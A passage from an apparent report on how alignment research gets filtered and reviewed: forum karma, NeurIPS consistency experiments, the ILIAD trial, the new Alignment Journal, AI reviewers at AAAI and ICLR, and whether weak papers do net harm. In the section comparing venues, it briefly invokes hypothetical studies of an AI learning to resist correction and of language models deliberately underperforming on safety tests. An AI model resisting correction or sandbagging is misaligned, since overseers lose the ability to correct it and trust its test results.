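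Three posts a week is about 13 a month, so on the hypothetical forum with 50 good posts a month, even perfect editors could include only 26% of them. The editors also choose from all of LessWrong's subjects, and they avoid news and announcements that won't matter in a few years. Someone who reads only the Curated posts will see some excellent essays but can't keep up with alignment research.

Editors can correct for some of karma's biases. The EA Forum's staff set a somewhat higher bar for community posts in the forum's email digest because they know that such posts get more karma than they would otherwise deserve. But editors have biases too. The team that chooses LessWrong's Curated posts also runs the Alignment Forum, where one team member admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability. If the same people overlook a subject both when they invite members and when they choose Curated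 posts, authors who write about it lose readers in both places.

Annual surveys cover much more research. The shallow review of technical AI safety in 2025 would let a newcomer find the main research agendas in an afternoon. It includes arXiv papers that never received a forum vote, and it groups work by subject, so readers can find work in a small research area even when popular essays get more attention. Readers still have to judge the individual papers for themselves.

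Surveys also go out of date quickly. The 2025 review covers work up to 30 November of that year, so by October 2026 it was missing more than ten months of research. A reader could use it to find the few agendas relevant to their own work, then follow the researchers behind them through LessWrong's Subscribed tab, which shows posts and comments from chosen users whatever their karma. The reader would then see new work by those researchers, including posts that drop out of view within a day, but would still depend on others to notice a newcomer's first good post.

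## Peer review by journals and conferences

A journal editor looks at every submission and finds specialists to read the promising ones closely, including those by unknown authors. On a forum, a newcomer's good post can go unread because nobody has to open it.

At a journal, an editor first checks each submission, a step called desk review. Submissions that pass usually go to two or more reviewers, who write reports, and the authors then reply and revise. Conferences work much the same way, except that everyone submits by the same deadline and many reviewers have submitted papers of their own.

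### What formal review can add

A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its author fixes a mistake, whereas a forum author can thank the critic and leave the mistake in place. *Karma Police* kept a faulty range in a calculation this way. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, an update from the organisers of a conference series on alignment theory, adds that reviewers can make authors compare their work with the existing literature. Authors also have less reason to please non-experts, who don't decide whether the paper appears.

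A journal also publishes one fixed version of a paper with a permanent identifier, which other researchers can cite and universities will count when they hire. Workshop papers and forum posts help an academic career much less. People who explain AI risk to the public also prefer to cite peer-reviewed work.

That preference can backfire when an overclaim gets through review, as the "hot mess" paper's forecast about industrial accidents did.

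### Why many alignment researchers avoid it

Most researchers complain first about how long peer review delays publication. Review can take months, and an author who misses a conference's yearly deadline has to wait or look for another conference. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for alignment work that is "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", and much of what people post on the forums fits that description.

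An author can put a preprint online and submit it to a conference on the same day. Colleagues can then read the work immediately and wait only for the reviewers' verdict. The wait matters more to people who can't judge the paper themselves, such as funders and researchers in other fields.

Finding suitable reviewers is a harder problem. In a 2016 survey, 75% of journal editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to agree to review. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment research, argue that traditional journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature. They describe conference reviewers as rushed and poorly motivated, and think machine-learning conferences put too much emphasis on short-term improvements in AI capabilities.

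Conceptual work is an especially poor fit for peer review. Reviewers can check an experiment's results, but an essay on what it means for an AI system to have goals may contain neither data nor a proof. When someone asked whether the new journal would take speculative philosophy, a member of its team answered that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a young technical journal. Riedel, one of the founders, also asks whether reviewers could meaningfully improve such work, but he adds that starting a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters.

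Some of the avoidance comes from distrust. According to the *Proceedings of ILIAD* organisers, some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and keep reinventing old ideas, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, obsessed with credentials and reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers see a lot of truth in both complaints.

### How far reviewers agree

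If peer review measured quality well, two groups of reviewers would usually reach the same decision about a paper. Researchers have tested this less often than one might expect. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* reviews randomised experiments on peer review and finds that few studies have tested its effects causally.

NeurIPS ran the best-known test of peer review in machine learning in 2014, when its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that both committees judged, both accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Most of the agreement was about rejections. Of the 43 or 44 papers that each committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

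The committees did better than chance. Two committees that each accepted 26% of papers at random would disagree about 39% of the time.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many good papers such a process rejects. Suppose 26% of submissions are good, so there is room for exactly the good ones. Each committee accepts a share *a* of the good papers and a share *b* of the rest, and the two committees make their mistakes independently. To match the experiment, *a* and *b* have to satisfy

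0.26*a* + 0.74*b* = 0.26

0.26*a*² + 0.74*b*² = 22/166

The first equation sets the overall acceptance rate and the second sets how often both committees accept the same paper. The solution is *a* = 0.69 and *b* = 0.11. Each committee would then reject 31% of the good papers, and 31% of the papers it accepted would not be good.

Authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. If they sent every one to a second, equally unreliable conference, about 90% of the good papers would be accepted somewhere, but so would 21% of the others. The share of accepted papers that are good would fall from 69% to 60%, and the second attempt would take several more months and another set of reviewers.

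The model probably overestimates how accurately conferences review papers, because committees can share a bias. If nearly every reviewer thinks a paper without benchmark results isn't real research, two committees will both reject a good conceptual paper, and that will count as agreement in the experiment. Alignment theorists worry about this kind of mistake, and running the review twice can't detect it.

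NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun the process. It's mildly encouraging that decisions had not become much less consistent, given how much the conference had grown. The analysis also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to raise quality by being more selective.

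Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the 2014 submissions in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, since an overclaimed paper can collect plenty, but the result suggests that review is better at filtering out bad work than at ranking the rest.

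### A trial at the ILIAD conference

ILIAD's organisers tried to build a review process for the mathematical and conceptual work that conferences handle badly. They invited submissions for the proceedings of the first ILIAD conference, which about 120 people attended in Berkeley in August and September 2024.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that its nine workshop papers came out more than eight months after the conference. It calls the delay "silly" and says two months should be the maximum. The organizers had little experience of running a review process, and it wasn't their main job. They randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise, and it was hard to apply a consistent standard.

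The organisers received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and thought the overall quality was good. That is their own opinion, and nine papers are a small sample. The trial shows that authors in this field will submit to a formal review if one is offered.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the paper's own abstract and tells readers what to expect. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper, the total came to about $850 a paper.

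The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies after the conference. The organisers suspect that paying reviewers for the whole exchange would help, but they can't be sure, because the conference deadline may have sped up the first reports as much as the money did. When they described these results, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

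The reviewer abstracts are the most promising part of the trial. In one paper, Aryeh Brill presented a mathematical model in which general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once an AI system is large enough. His reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits suddenly appear above the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which parameter values are realistic. Brill's abstract didn't exaggerate, but anyone who read only that could easily have taken the result for a prediction about real systems.

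Another reviewer called a theorem about random neural networks useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", which authors seldom say about their own work. A third reviewer warned that a paper on decision theory needed strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic.

The organisers asked reviewers for 150 to 500 words and told them to describe weaknesses concretely without giving an overall verdict. They had expected quarrels with authors over the wording, but there were few. Authors have some leverage, because they can withdraw a paper if there is no agreement on the review's text, and an editor who wants the paper may press the reviewer to soften the review.

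Nobody has tested whether these abstracts change what readers believe. In a trial by Yavchitz and colleagues, clinicians hardly reacted to two sentences of limitations, but a reviewer abstract is much longer and comes from someone with no stake in the paper. The same kind of trial would be easy to run with alignment researchers.

### The Alignment Journal

In early 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a permanent journal based on this model. MacKinlay is a former researcher at Australia's national science agency, and Riedel is a physicist at NTT Research. They run the journal's operations, while eight senior editors decide what to publish.

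The Alignment Journal focuses on theory. A submission must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want negative results, including refutations of published work and counterexamples to claimed guarantees. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues that a consistency test can reward irrelevant features would fit well. The founders did not initially plan to publish replications of experiments, which the field also lacks.

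To prevent overclaiming, the journal requires authors to give each caveat a prominence that matches its seriousness, in the abstract if necessary. The editors will also reject a correct paper unless it would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This standard is demanding and subjective, and the NeurIPS results suggest that editors will often disagree about whether a paper meets it.

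Each submission would go through these steps:

1. The author posts a preprint on arXiv or a similar archive and submits it.
2. An editor does a desk review.
3. The paper appears on the journal's website, where anyone can offer to review it. Editors choose among the volunteers and recruit others.
4. Reviewers write their reports, then discuss the paper privately with one another and the authors.
5. If the editors accept the paper, one reviewer writes the reviewer abstract, and the journal names the reviewers by default.

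Self-nomination is useful because, like commenting on the forums, it draws people who find the work interesting. Unlike the forums, it also has an editor who can turn down volunteers without the right expertise.

Anonymity protects junior reviewers who criticise senior authors. But the journal names reviewers only when it accepts a paper, so a reviewer whose unfair review gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous, as the founders acknowledge. The public list at least lets outsiders see which submissions the journal reviewed and never published, so they could check whether some were wrongly rejected. It may also deter authors who don't want a public rejection.

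The Alignment Journal's founders proposed a starting formula for paying reviewers, with a base of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would earn another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper that arrives two weeks early and includes the abstract would earn $1,500. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 a paper, or 1.5% to 6% of the $50,000 to $200,000 they think a typical American research paper costs to produce.

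Paying reviewers also creates problems. Reviewers may argue with editors about whether a review was excellent, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may be generous to friends. Some of the best-qualified people can't accept the money, including many government researchers and students on certain visas. The journal plans to let them direct it to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

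The founders warned that the project could fail through poor execution, which could create a "status-chasing bottleneck", add to the noise in alignment research, or waste researchers' time. Poor coordination with similar projects could also hold the field back. They promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community and the editors think the journal is worth having. Accepted papers would stay online even if the journal closed.

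*The Alignment Journal* hasn't run long enough to test any of this. Its founders hoped to open submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began inviting selected authors in September, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could submit. They now call the reviewer abstract a "review summary".

On that date the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review and none published, so there was no turnaround time to report. All four are theoretical or conceptual. Together they needed nine reviewers but had three, and two of the papers had no reviewers.

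The long-term goal is to publish about a month after submission, though the founders said they wouldn't manage this at first. If reviewers take the full four weeks, no time is left to recruit them, revise the paper or write the summary. Bonuses for early reviews can speed up people who have already agreed to review, but the October list suggests that finding reviewers may take longer than the reviewing itself.

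The editors' connections should help the journal find reviewers. The editors include researchers at MIT, Stanford and University College London, people from independent alignment groups, and a team lead at Google DeepMind. But the field is so small that many qualified reviewers will know the authors or work for an organisation with an interest in the result. The journal will need a strict policy on conflicts of interest, which the founders had not yet decided when they set out their plans.

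### Help from AI reviewers

AI systems could relieve the shortage of reviewers, and conferences have already tried them on a large scale. The Alignment Journal's survey of these tools summarises the two biggest experiments.

AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review. The reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. The system generated them all in under 24 hours, for less than $1 a paper.

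Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The gap was largest for finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2. The AI did worse on the other three because it overemphasised minor issues, made technical errors and sometimes gave unhelpful advice. In written comments, people complained most about its weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

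Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation, although 46.6% said it had caught problems that humans would struggle to find. Both can be true because a reviewer can learn about an error and still think the paper deserves the same decision. But the gap suggests that survey ratings exaggerate the effect of AI reviews on what gets published. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, which is understandable because the AI reviewer can't reject their papers. Respondents may also have had stronger opinions than people who didn't answer.

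Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert errors into 120 accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions, and checked whether the AI reviewer found them. AAAI's system, which examined each paper in several stages, detected on average 21 percentage points more of the errors than a single prompt did. This is good evidence that the extra stages help, though less so for real mistakes, which may be subtler than inserted ones.

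At ICLR 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, rude language and questions that the paper had already answered. It privately suggested changes to the reviewers before authors saw the reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in all. In blind comparisons, people preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer and more substantial replies to authors.

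This is stronger evidence than the AAAI survey because the AI checked a random selection of reviews. Still, almost three-quarters of reviewers ignored the advice, and the 89% covers only reviews that reviewers chose to revise. Clearer reviews help authors but don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research in economics and policy, has compared AI and human ratings directly. In preliminary results from 33 to 45 papers, the strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as humans agreed with each other. The NeurIPS experiments make this result less impressive, because a model can match the typical reviewer and still disagree with another reviewer about half the papers either would accept.

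A conference that uses one AI system to review every paper may also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas human reviewers make different mistakes from one another. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would start writing for the AI and that committee members would give its reviews too much weight.

The Alignment Journal plans to use AI first to find reviewers. A model can identify when a game theorist and an alignment researcher are working on the same problem but using different terms, and an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds. The founders also want AI to flag errors during desk review that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two. Later, they might return flagged papers to authors automatically. Authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problem, so a false alarm would take some of their time, but the paper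 could still be accepted.

Reviewers will probably see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't shape their first impression. They may use AI if they disclose it. Authors may use AI freely, without the labelled blocks that LessWrong requires, but they remain responsible for every claim. Editors may run a detector for machine-written text and would treat a positive result as a reason to look more closely.

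### One essay and one experiment

The best venue depends on the work. Two invented examples are an essay arguing that an AI system trained to accept correction could learn to resist it, and an experiment, with no new theory, that measures how often four language models deliberately do badly on a safety test.

| | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Machine-learning conference | Alignment Journal |
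|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate for established LessWrong users; about three days for a decision by the Alignment Forum | Months, plus any wait for the next deadline | Goal of about a month, with no results yet |
| Cost | Readers' time | Reviewers' unpaid time, registration and travel | About $3,000 in planned reviewer pay; free to authors |
| Expertise for the essay | Plenty of readers know the earlier arguments | Few reviewers do | Editors choose people who do |
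| Expertise for the experiment | Few commenters check methods | Many reviewers can, though they may be rushed | Reviewers probably never see it |
| False rejection of the essay | It may drop out of view within days | Likely, because it has no experiments | Possible if the argument is too loose to test |
| False rejection of the experiment | It may drop out of view within days | Common, since committees often disagree | Almost certain at desk review |

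The author should probably post the essay on LessWrong first. Readers there comment for free and may show within a day that the argument is old or confused. If the argument survives, the author can turn the essay into a precise paper, put that on arXiv or PhilPapers and submit it to the journal. The two venues complement each other because forum readers are good at judging whether an argument matters, and the journal would pay someone to check every step.

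The experiment is best suited to a conference, with a preprint online from the first day. It needs reviewers who will look for missing controls, and conferences have far more of them than the forums do. One rejection shouldn't discourage the researchers much, because a second committee would often have decided differently.

The journal would become an option if the team also proved something general, such as a limit on what any test of this kind can detect. The team couldn't publish the same paper at both venues, but the journal accepts substantial extensions of conference papers, so they could present the experiment at a conference now and submit the theory later.

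## Whether low-quality papers do more harm than good

The claim that low-quality papers do more harm than good means that an overclaimed paper can leave the field worse off than if it had never been published. This is stronger than saying that a flawed paper is worth less than a good one, since a flawed paper can still be worth having. To test the claim, we have to count anything useful that readers get from the paper as well as the damage it does.

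The balance of harm and good probably varies from paper to paper. The worst papers, or the few that newspapers report, may do more harm than good, while the average weak post that 30 people skim and forget may not.

### Readers' time and misguided follow-up

An obviously bad paper wastes little of each reader's time, because an experienced reader gives up after the abstract. If a paper overclaims convincingly, people may read for half an hour before they reach the table that contradicts the title, and an expert may spend a day explaining the problem to everyone else. Enough of these papers can also put readers off unknown authors altogether.

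Follow-up work can waste far more time, since a team that builds on a false result may lose months. Some of that effort is still useful. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, started from Burns and colleagues' method and learned why consistency can't identify what a model knows. The waste is worst when several teams discover that a result doesn't hold and none of them publishes the finding, because the next team then makes the same mistake.

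Publishing a refutation only modestly reduces how often a paper is cited. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, tracked citations of 228 psychology papers after other researchers had failed to reproduce their results. They estimated that the papers received on average 14% fewer citations than they otherwise would have, and that the gap grew over time.

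*Pandora's Box* summarises a study that found no decline. The study used three large projects that repeated experiments from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had more citations than papers whose findings replicated, and the gap didn't change after the failures became public. The study may have measured citations too soon to detect the gradual decline that Clark and colleagues found. Experts had predicted the projects' results well, so some people could recognise the weak findings, but others still cited them.

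Retraction, when a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a larger effect. *Self-correction in science* reports that it cut citations by more than half in the following years, though retracted papers still received about two a year. Alignment research probably does no better, since forum authors don't have to correct a refuted post.

Criticism might even attract attention. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) compared papers published in the same year and found that those criticised in formal comments had more citations on average than the rest. One of them, the most cited paper in *Physical Review Letters*, had over 20,000 citations. But critics tend to choose prominent targets, so the comments may not have caused the extra citations. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) explains that the effect is hard to predict because a critical letter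 could warn readers away from a paper or revive interest in one they were starting to forget.

Citation counts are a rough measure of wasted work, because people also cite a paper to criticise it or to fill out a list. None of these studies covered alignment research. Still, they are evidence that a bad result can do lasting harm even after somebody has refuted it.

### Policy and reputation

False reassurances can persist in medicine. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* lists several misconceptions that spread through academic publishing for decades, including the belief that patients who take opioids for chronic pain run little risk of addiction. It argues that once such a claim is established, a bias towards citing positive evidence makes it harder to correct. Few myths of this kind seem to have been confirmed, although the paper suggests there are more.

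In AI safety, false reassurance could lead a company to trust a lie detector that doesn't work. A false alarm could lead a government to write rules about a behaviour that appears only in a contrived experiment, or to ignore the next warning, which might be real.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes a less direct route to harm in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build highly capable AI but also needs a safety strategy. One expert's theory implies that racing is reckless, while another's, read generously, might allow it. The executive adopts the more permissive theory, and an even more convenient version of it spreads through the company.

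If that is how companies choose, a weak paper can do harm without changing anyone's mind, by giving people a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. But someone looking for an excuse can usually find another, so removing any single paper might make little difference. There doesn't seem to be a documented case in which a flawed alignment paper changed a law or a decision to release a model, although the forecast from the "hot mess" paper and the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker both reached a much wider audience than their evidence justified.

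Publicity for rough work can also help. One of ILIAD's organisers thought that frightening demonstrations were less exciting as science than deeper research but probably had much more influence on policy. That influence is valuable if the warning is correct, which it can be even when the demonstration is limited.

Authors who overclaim may also damage their colleagues' reputations. Some academics already think alignment researchers are sloppy, and they are unlikely to check which ones are. Summerfield and colleagues, for example, criticised scheming research as a whole. Nobody seems to have measured how many collaborators or how much funding the field loses this way, so the evidence is mostly people's impressions.

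### The median researcher

Wentworth has also argued that weak work can lower the standards of a whole field. In *The median researcher problem*, he claims that roughly average researchers, not the best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread. Before psychology's replication crisis, in which many well-known results failed on retesting, the best psychologists may have understood enough statistics to spot a bad study. But if the typical psychologist didn't, bad studies could still become famous.

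When other researchers far outnumber experts, an exciting but flawed paper can spread further than a careful one, even if no expert recommends it. Suppose a field has 10 experts and 90 other researchers. If 40% of the others and none of the experts recommend the flawed paper, it gets 36 recommendations. If 20% of the others and nine of the experts recommend the careful paper, it gets 27.

Now suppose an expert's recommendation counts five times as much as anyone else's. The careful paper wins by 63 to 36. But if the field grows to 1,000 people and still has only 10 experts, the flawed paper wins again, by 396 to 243. Average researchers therefore do the most damage if they don't defer to experts, or if the field grows much faster than the number of experts.

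Several commenters doubted that average researchers matter much. One thought a small minority probably had most of the influence, and another pointed to the people who run laboratories and can insist on good methods. A third observed that average engineers copy the best ones because everyone can see whose machine works. That last point is less reassuring for alignment, where it's often unclear for years whether an idea works.

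Researchers may also do bad research because of poor incentives rather than ignorance. One commenter remembered a researcher who admitted, before the replication crisis, that the field's foundations were shaky but thought that was how things were done. Teaching such people more statistics wouldn't help much. Wentworth also pointed to differences in average IQ between students in fields that replicated well and students in fields that replicated badly, but a critic called this rather weak evidence for his claim. Psychologists also study noisier things than physicists do.

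Others disliked the suggestion that a small community of unusually competent people could outperform an entire field, because LessWrong readers would like to believe it of themselves. One of them considered a public replication crisis a fairly healthy sign. This commenter worried more about fields whose claims nobody could ever test by replication, and thought LessWrong sometimes came close to being such a field.

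### The turn to easy problems

*The Field of AI Alignment* applies similar reasoning to the problems that researchers choose. Wentworth thinks most researchers are "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He produces a small but tangible result, feels that he's making progress and gets more funding. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob has made anyone safer, but funders can see that he has produced something. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on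 whatever gives quick results.

Wentworth thinks newcomers also avoid hard problems by reflex. They glimpse the real difficulty, don't know where to start, and go back to an easier version, with a reason why it will still help. He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he thinks mostly attract ordinary science students who lack the technical background to start on the hard problems. He would prefer people with about the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, in a community mostly separate from the existing one.

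Wentworth's account has some obvious gaps. He largely assumes that the field is working on the wrong problems, and links to arguments for this elsewhere. He acknowledges that the same selection would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones, so his account can explain why Bob's work is popular without showing that it's useless. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One critic thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. A commenter from MATS, a selective programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, said that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its recent participants.

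Even if Bob described a modest result accurately and explained its limitations well, Wentworth would still object to his choice of problem. Better writing would help only if Bob had presented his result as progress on a harder problem. Much of Wentworth's complaint is therefore about research priorities, and it would apply even to a field full of careful papers.

### Whether more funding would help

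In an argument about public funding, Wentworth said that a little bad research mostly doesn't matter as long as competent people can get on with their work. He thought it becomes harmful when there is so much of it that good researchers can't find one another, newcomers learn from the bad work, and officials who ask a typical expert get a bad answer. If a government spent $100 billion a year on alignment, he expected useless projects to make up more than 90% of the field and the people running them to decide who got the next grants.

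People who disagreed pointed out that machine learning is huge and gets a lot of public money, yet makes progress. Its conferences reject most submissions, and experiments give quick feedback. Another commenter credited France's many permanent, publicly funded research posts for its success in pure mathematics, where it had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. Someone replied that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas alignment researchers may agree that the mathematics is right and still not know whether it is relevant to real AI systems.

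Wentworth, one of the best-known critics of weak alignment research, reached a more cautious conclusion than his examples suggest. He was confident that a large amount of poorly directed money would do less than a tenth of the good people might expect from its size. But leaving aside the chance that it would speed up AI development, he was much less sure whether the overall effect would be good or bad, and he didn't claim to have shown that weak research does net harm through low quality alone.

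### The case for publishing weak work

Most researchers produce weak work before they produce anything good, and publishing it gets them criticism they can learn from. Many newcomers to alignment have no supervisor who could give them the same criticism privately. If nobody published until their work was excellent, fewer people in the field might learn to reach that standard.

Weak results can also help other researchers. Daniels-Koch's point that universities produce too few rough ideas applies to failed experiments too. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter recalled that cognitive neuroscientists took a long time to realise how much effort they were wasting by repeating others' failed studies. A short, clumsy post about a failed experiment could save another team a month, as long as it describes the experiment accurately.

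One alignment researcher suggested, while saying they didn't really believe it, that research fads might have some benefit because they encourage people to build tools that later prove useful for something else. They gave the example of sparse autoencoders, which try to break down a model's internal activity into simpler features. Another researcher replied that the existing code for these was often worse than useless and that they would rather spend a weekend rewriting it.

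Defenders of open publishing also say that people mostly ignore bad papers. That is probably true of most obviously bad ones, but people ignore good papers too. One commenter recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that an important paper on how models improve with size went almost unnoticed at first. Making an existing kind of model larger didn't seem novel. A strict filter run by the experts of the time might have rejected some of the field's most important work.

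### AI Safety Camp

Many of these arguments came up in a dispute about AI Safety Camp, a mostly online programme where small teams work on a project for a few months. Around the start of 2024, the programme warned that it might have to close for lack of money. It had 130 participants working on 26 projects at the time.

One critic found only two papers from 2022 or later among those listed as products of the camp, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. He argued that a few excellent projects account for most of the value of research, so counting new researchers was the wrong measure. Habryka, who assessed the camp for a fund that supports AI safety work, thought its earlier editions had been good. But he was unexcited by almost all of the research directions planned for a later edition and recommended against funding it.

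The organisers answered that the camp existed mainly to train people and had never aimed at prestigious papers. They deliberately set a lower bar than MATS, to reach people whom selective programmes miss. They argued that anyone who thought only selective programmes were worth running had to believe that those programmes never rejected a good applicant. That goes a bit too far, because a funder could accept that MATS rejects some good applicants and still think the camp was an expensive way to find them. But the organisers were right that a low bar can find people a high one misses. One alumnus, who had given the camp €5,000, said that four of the six people on his interpretability team had attended it. That is encouraging, though his team was unlikely to include people who attended and then left the field.

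The organisers had also commissioned Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which examined the careers of 101 past participants. Apart from their camp projects, 21 of them had published AI or AI safety work only after the camp. On closer inspection, eight seemed to have plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Arb Research estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each.

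The range of possible costs is wider than that. If only the four of 249 participants who called the camp pivotal in a survey had changed direction, the rate would be 1.6%. Under the same assumptions of 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost about $37,500 to $187,500. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that Arb Research's directors are camp alumni and that the organisers could comment before publication, but they describe Holton's investigation as independent.

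A bigger problem for this question is that the assessment assumes more AI safety research is good and that the camp has no negative effects. Holton and Yagudin didn't try to judge the quality of the research, because they thought that was too difficult. They used a simple model:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Allocation measures how well researchers are matched to projects, from 0 to 1. An extra researcher always helps if the other factors stay the same, but Wentworth worries that they don't. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 110, but the extra weak work makes good projects harder to find and allocation falls by 10%, total productivity becomes 110 × 0.9, or 99, slightly less than before. If allocation fell by 5%, productivity would rise to 104.5. We can't tell from the assessment which is closer to the truth.

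The dispute also showed how hard it is to judge unusual work. One of the organisers had been promoting an outsider's argument that nobody can permanently control advanced AI. The critic was at least 90% sure that this was crankery, and one of the posts had a karma score of −46. But he admitted that he hadn't read the underlying work, partly because it was so hard to read. The organiser asked what would follow if it had a 5% chance of being right, given how important the conclusion would be. That is a fair question, but it applies to every unreadable manuscript, and nobody has time to read them all.

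AI Safety Camp continued, running a tenth edition from January to April 2025, and its organisers reported published papers, grants for further research and people moving into full-time safety work. These reports give some support to the view that rough projects can lead to better ones, but they don't show whether the average project was worth doing.

### An account in researcher hours

Some of these costs and benefits can be put into the same unit. Suppose 200 people each spend half an hour on a weak paper, for a total of 100 hours. There is a 10% chance that it leads another team to waste 400 hours, for an expected cost of 40 hours. There is also a 5% chance that it contains something that saves other researchers 2,000 hours, which is worth 100 hours on average. The net effect is

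(0.05 × 2,000) − (200 × 0.5) − (0.10 × 400) = −40 hours

Now suppose the authors state the paper's limitations clearly. Readers can tell sooner whether it's relevant to them, which halves the reading time, and the chance of misguided follow-up falls to 2%:

(0.05 × 2,000) − (200 × 0.25) − (0.02 × 400) = +42 hours

The same experiment goes from doing harm to doing good because the authors described it better. Of the 82-hour improvement, 50 hours come from faster reading and 32 from less misguided follow-up. All these numbers are invented, so it's worth changing them to see which ones matter:

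| Version of the paper | Reading cost | Expected follow-up cost | Expected benefit | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 40 | 100 | −40 |
| Clear limitations | 50 | 8 | 100 | +42 |
| Clear limitations, but follow-up teams ignore them | 50 | 40 | 100 | +10 |
| Original, but 160 readers stop after three minutes | 28 | 40 | 100 | +32 |
| Original, with a 10% chance of being useful | 100 | 40 | 200 | +60 |
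| Original, with a 30% chance of misguided follow-up | 100 | 120 | 100 | −120 |
| Almost unread: 10 readers, 1% chance of misguided follow-up, 0.5% chance of being useful | 5 | 4 | 10 | +1 |
| Famous: 2,000 readers and ten times the follow-up cost, with the same benefit | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | −1,300 |

The result depends heavily on the chance that the paper is useful, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The original paper breaks even at a 7% chance, and the one with clearly stated limitations at 2.9%. If the limitations also deterred people who could have used the result, some of the gain would disappear. The example probably also overestimates how much follow-up teams would heed the limitations, since the clinicians in Yavchitz and colleagues' trial hardly reacted to them. But even if every follow-up team ignored them, the time saved in reading would be enough to make the paper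 worthwhile.

Fame doesn't necessarily make a paper harmful. If ten times as many readers also meant ten times the benefit, every number in the original account would grow tenfold. The net would be −400 hours, or +420 for the version with clear limitations. The famous paper in the table does so badly because its extra readers can't use the result, which seems likely when a technical paper reaches a general audience.

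The account also shows the danger of rejecting papers too freely. Out of 100 papers with clear limitations, about five would be useful and the other 95 would only take up people's time. The 100 papers would still save 4,200 more hours than they used. Rejecting half of them at random would cut this net saving to 2,100 hours. An editor who rejected half but kept four of the five useful papers would raise it from 4,200 to 5,100 hours, while keeping only three would lower it to 3,100. Editors therefore have to be quite good at recognising useful work before a strict filter helps.

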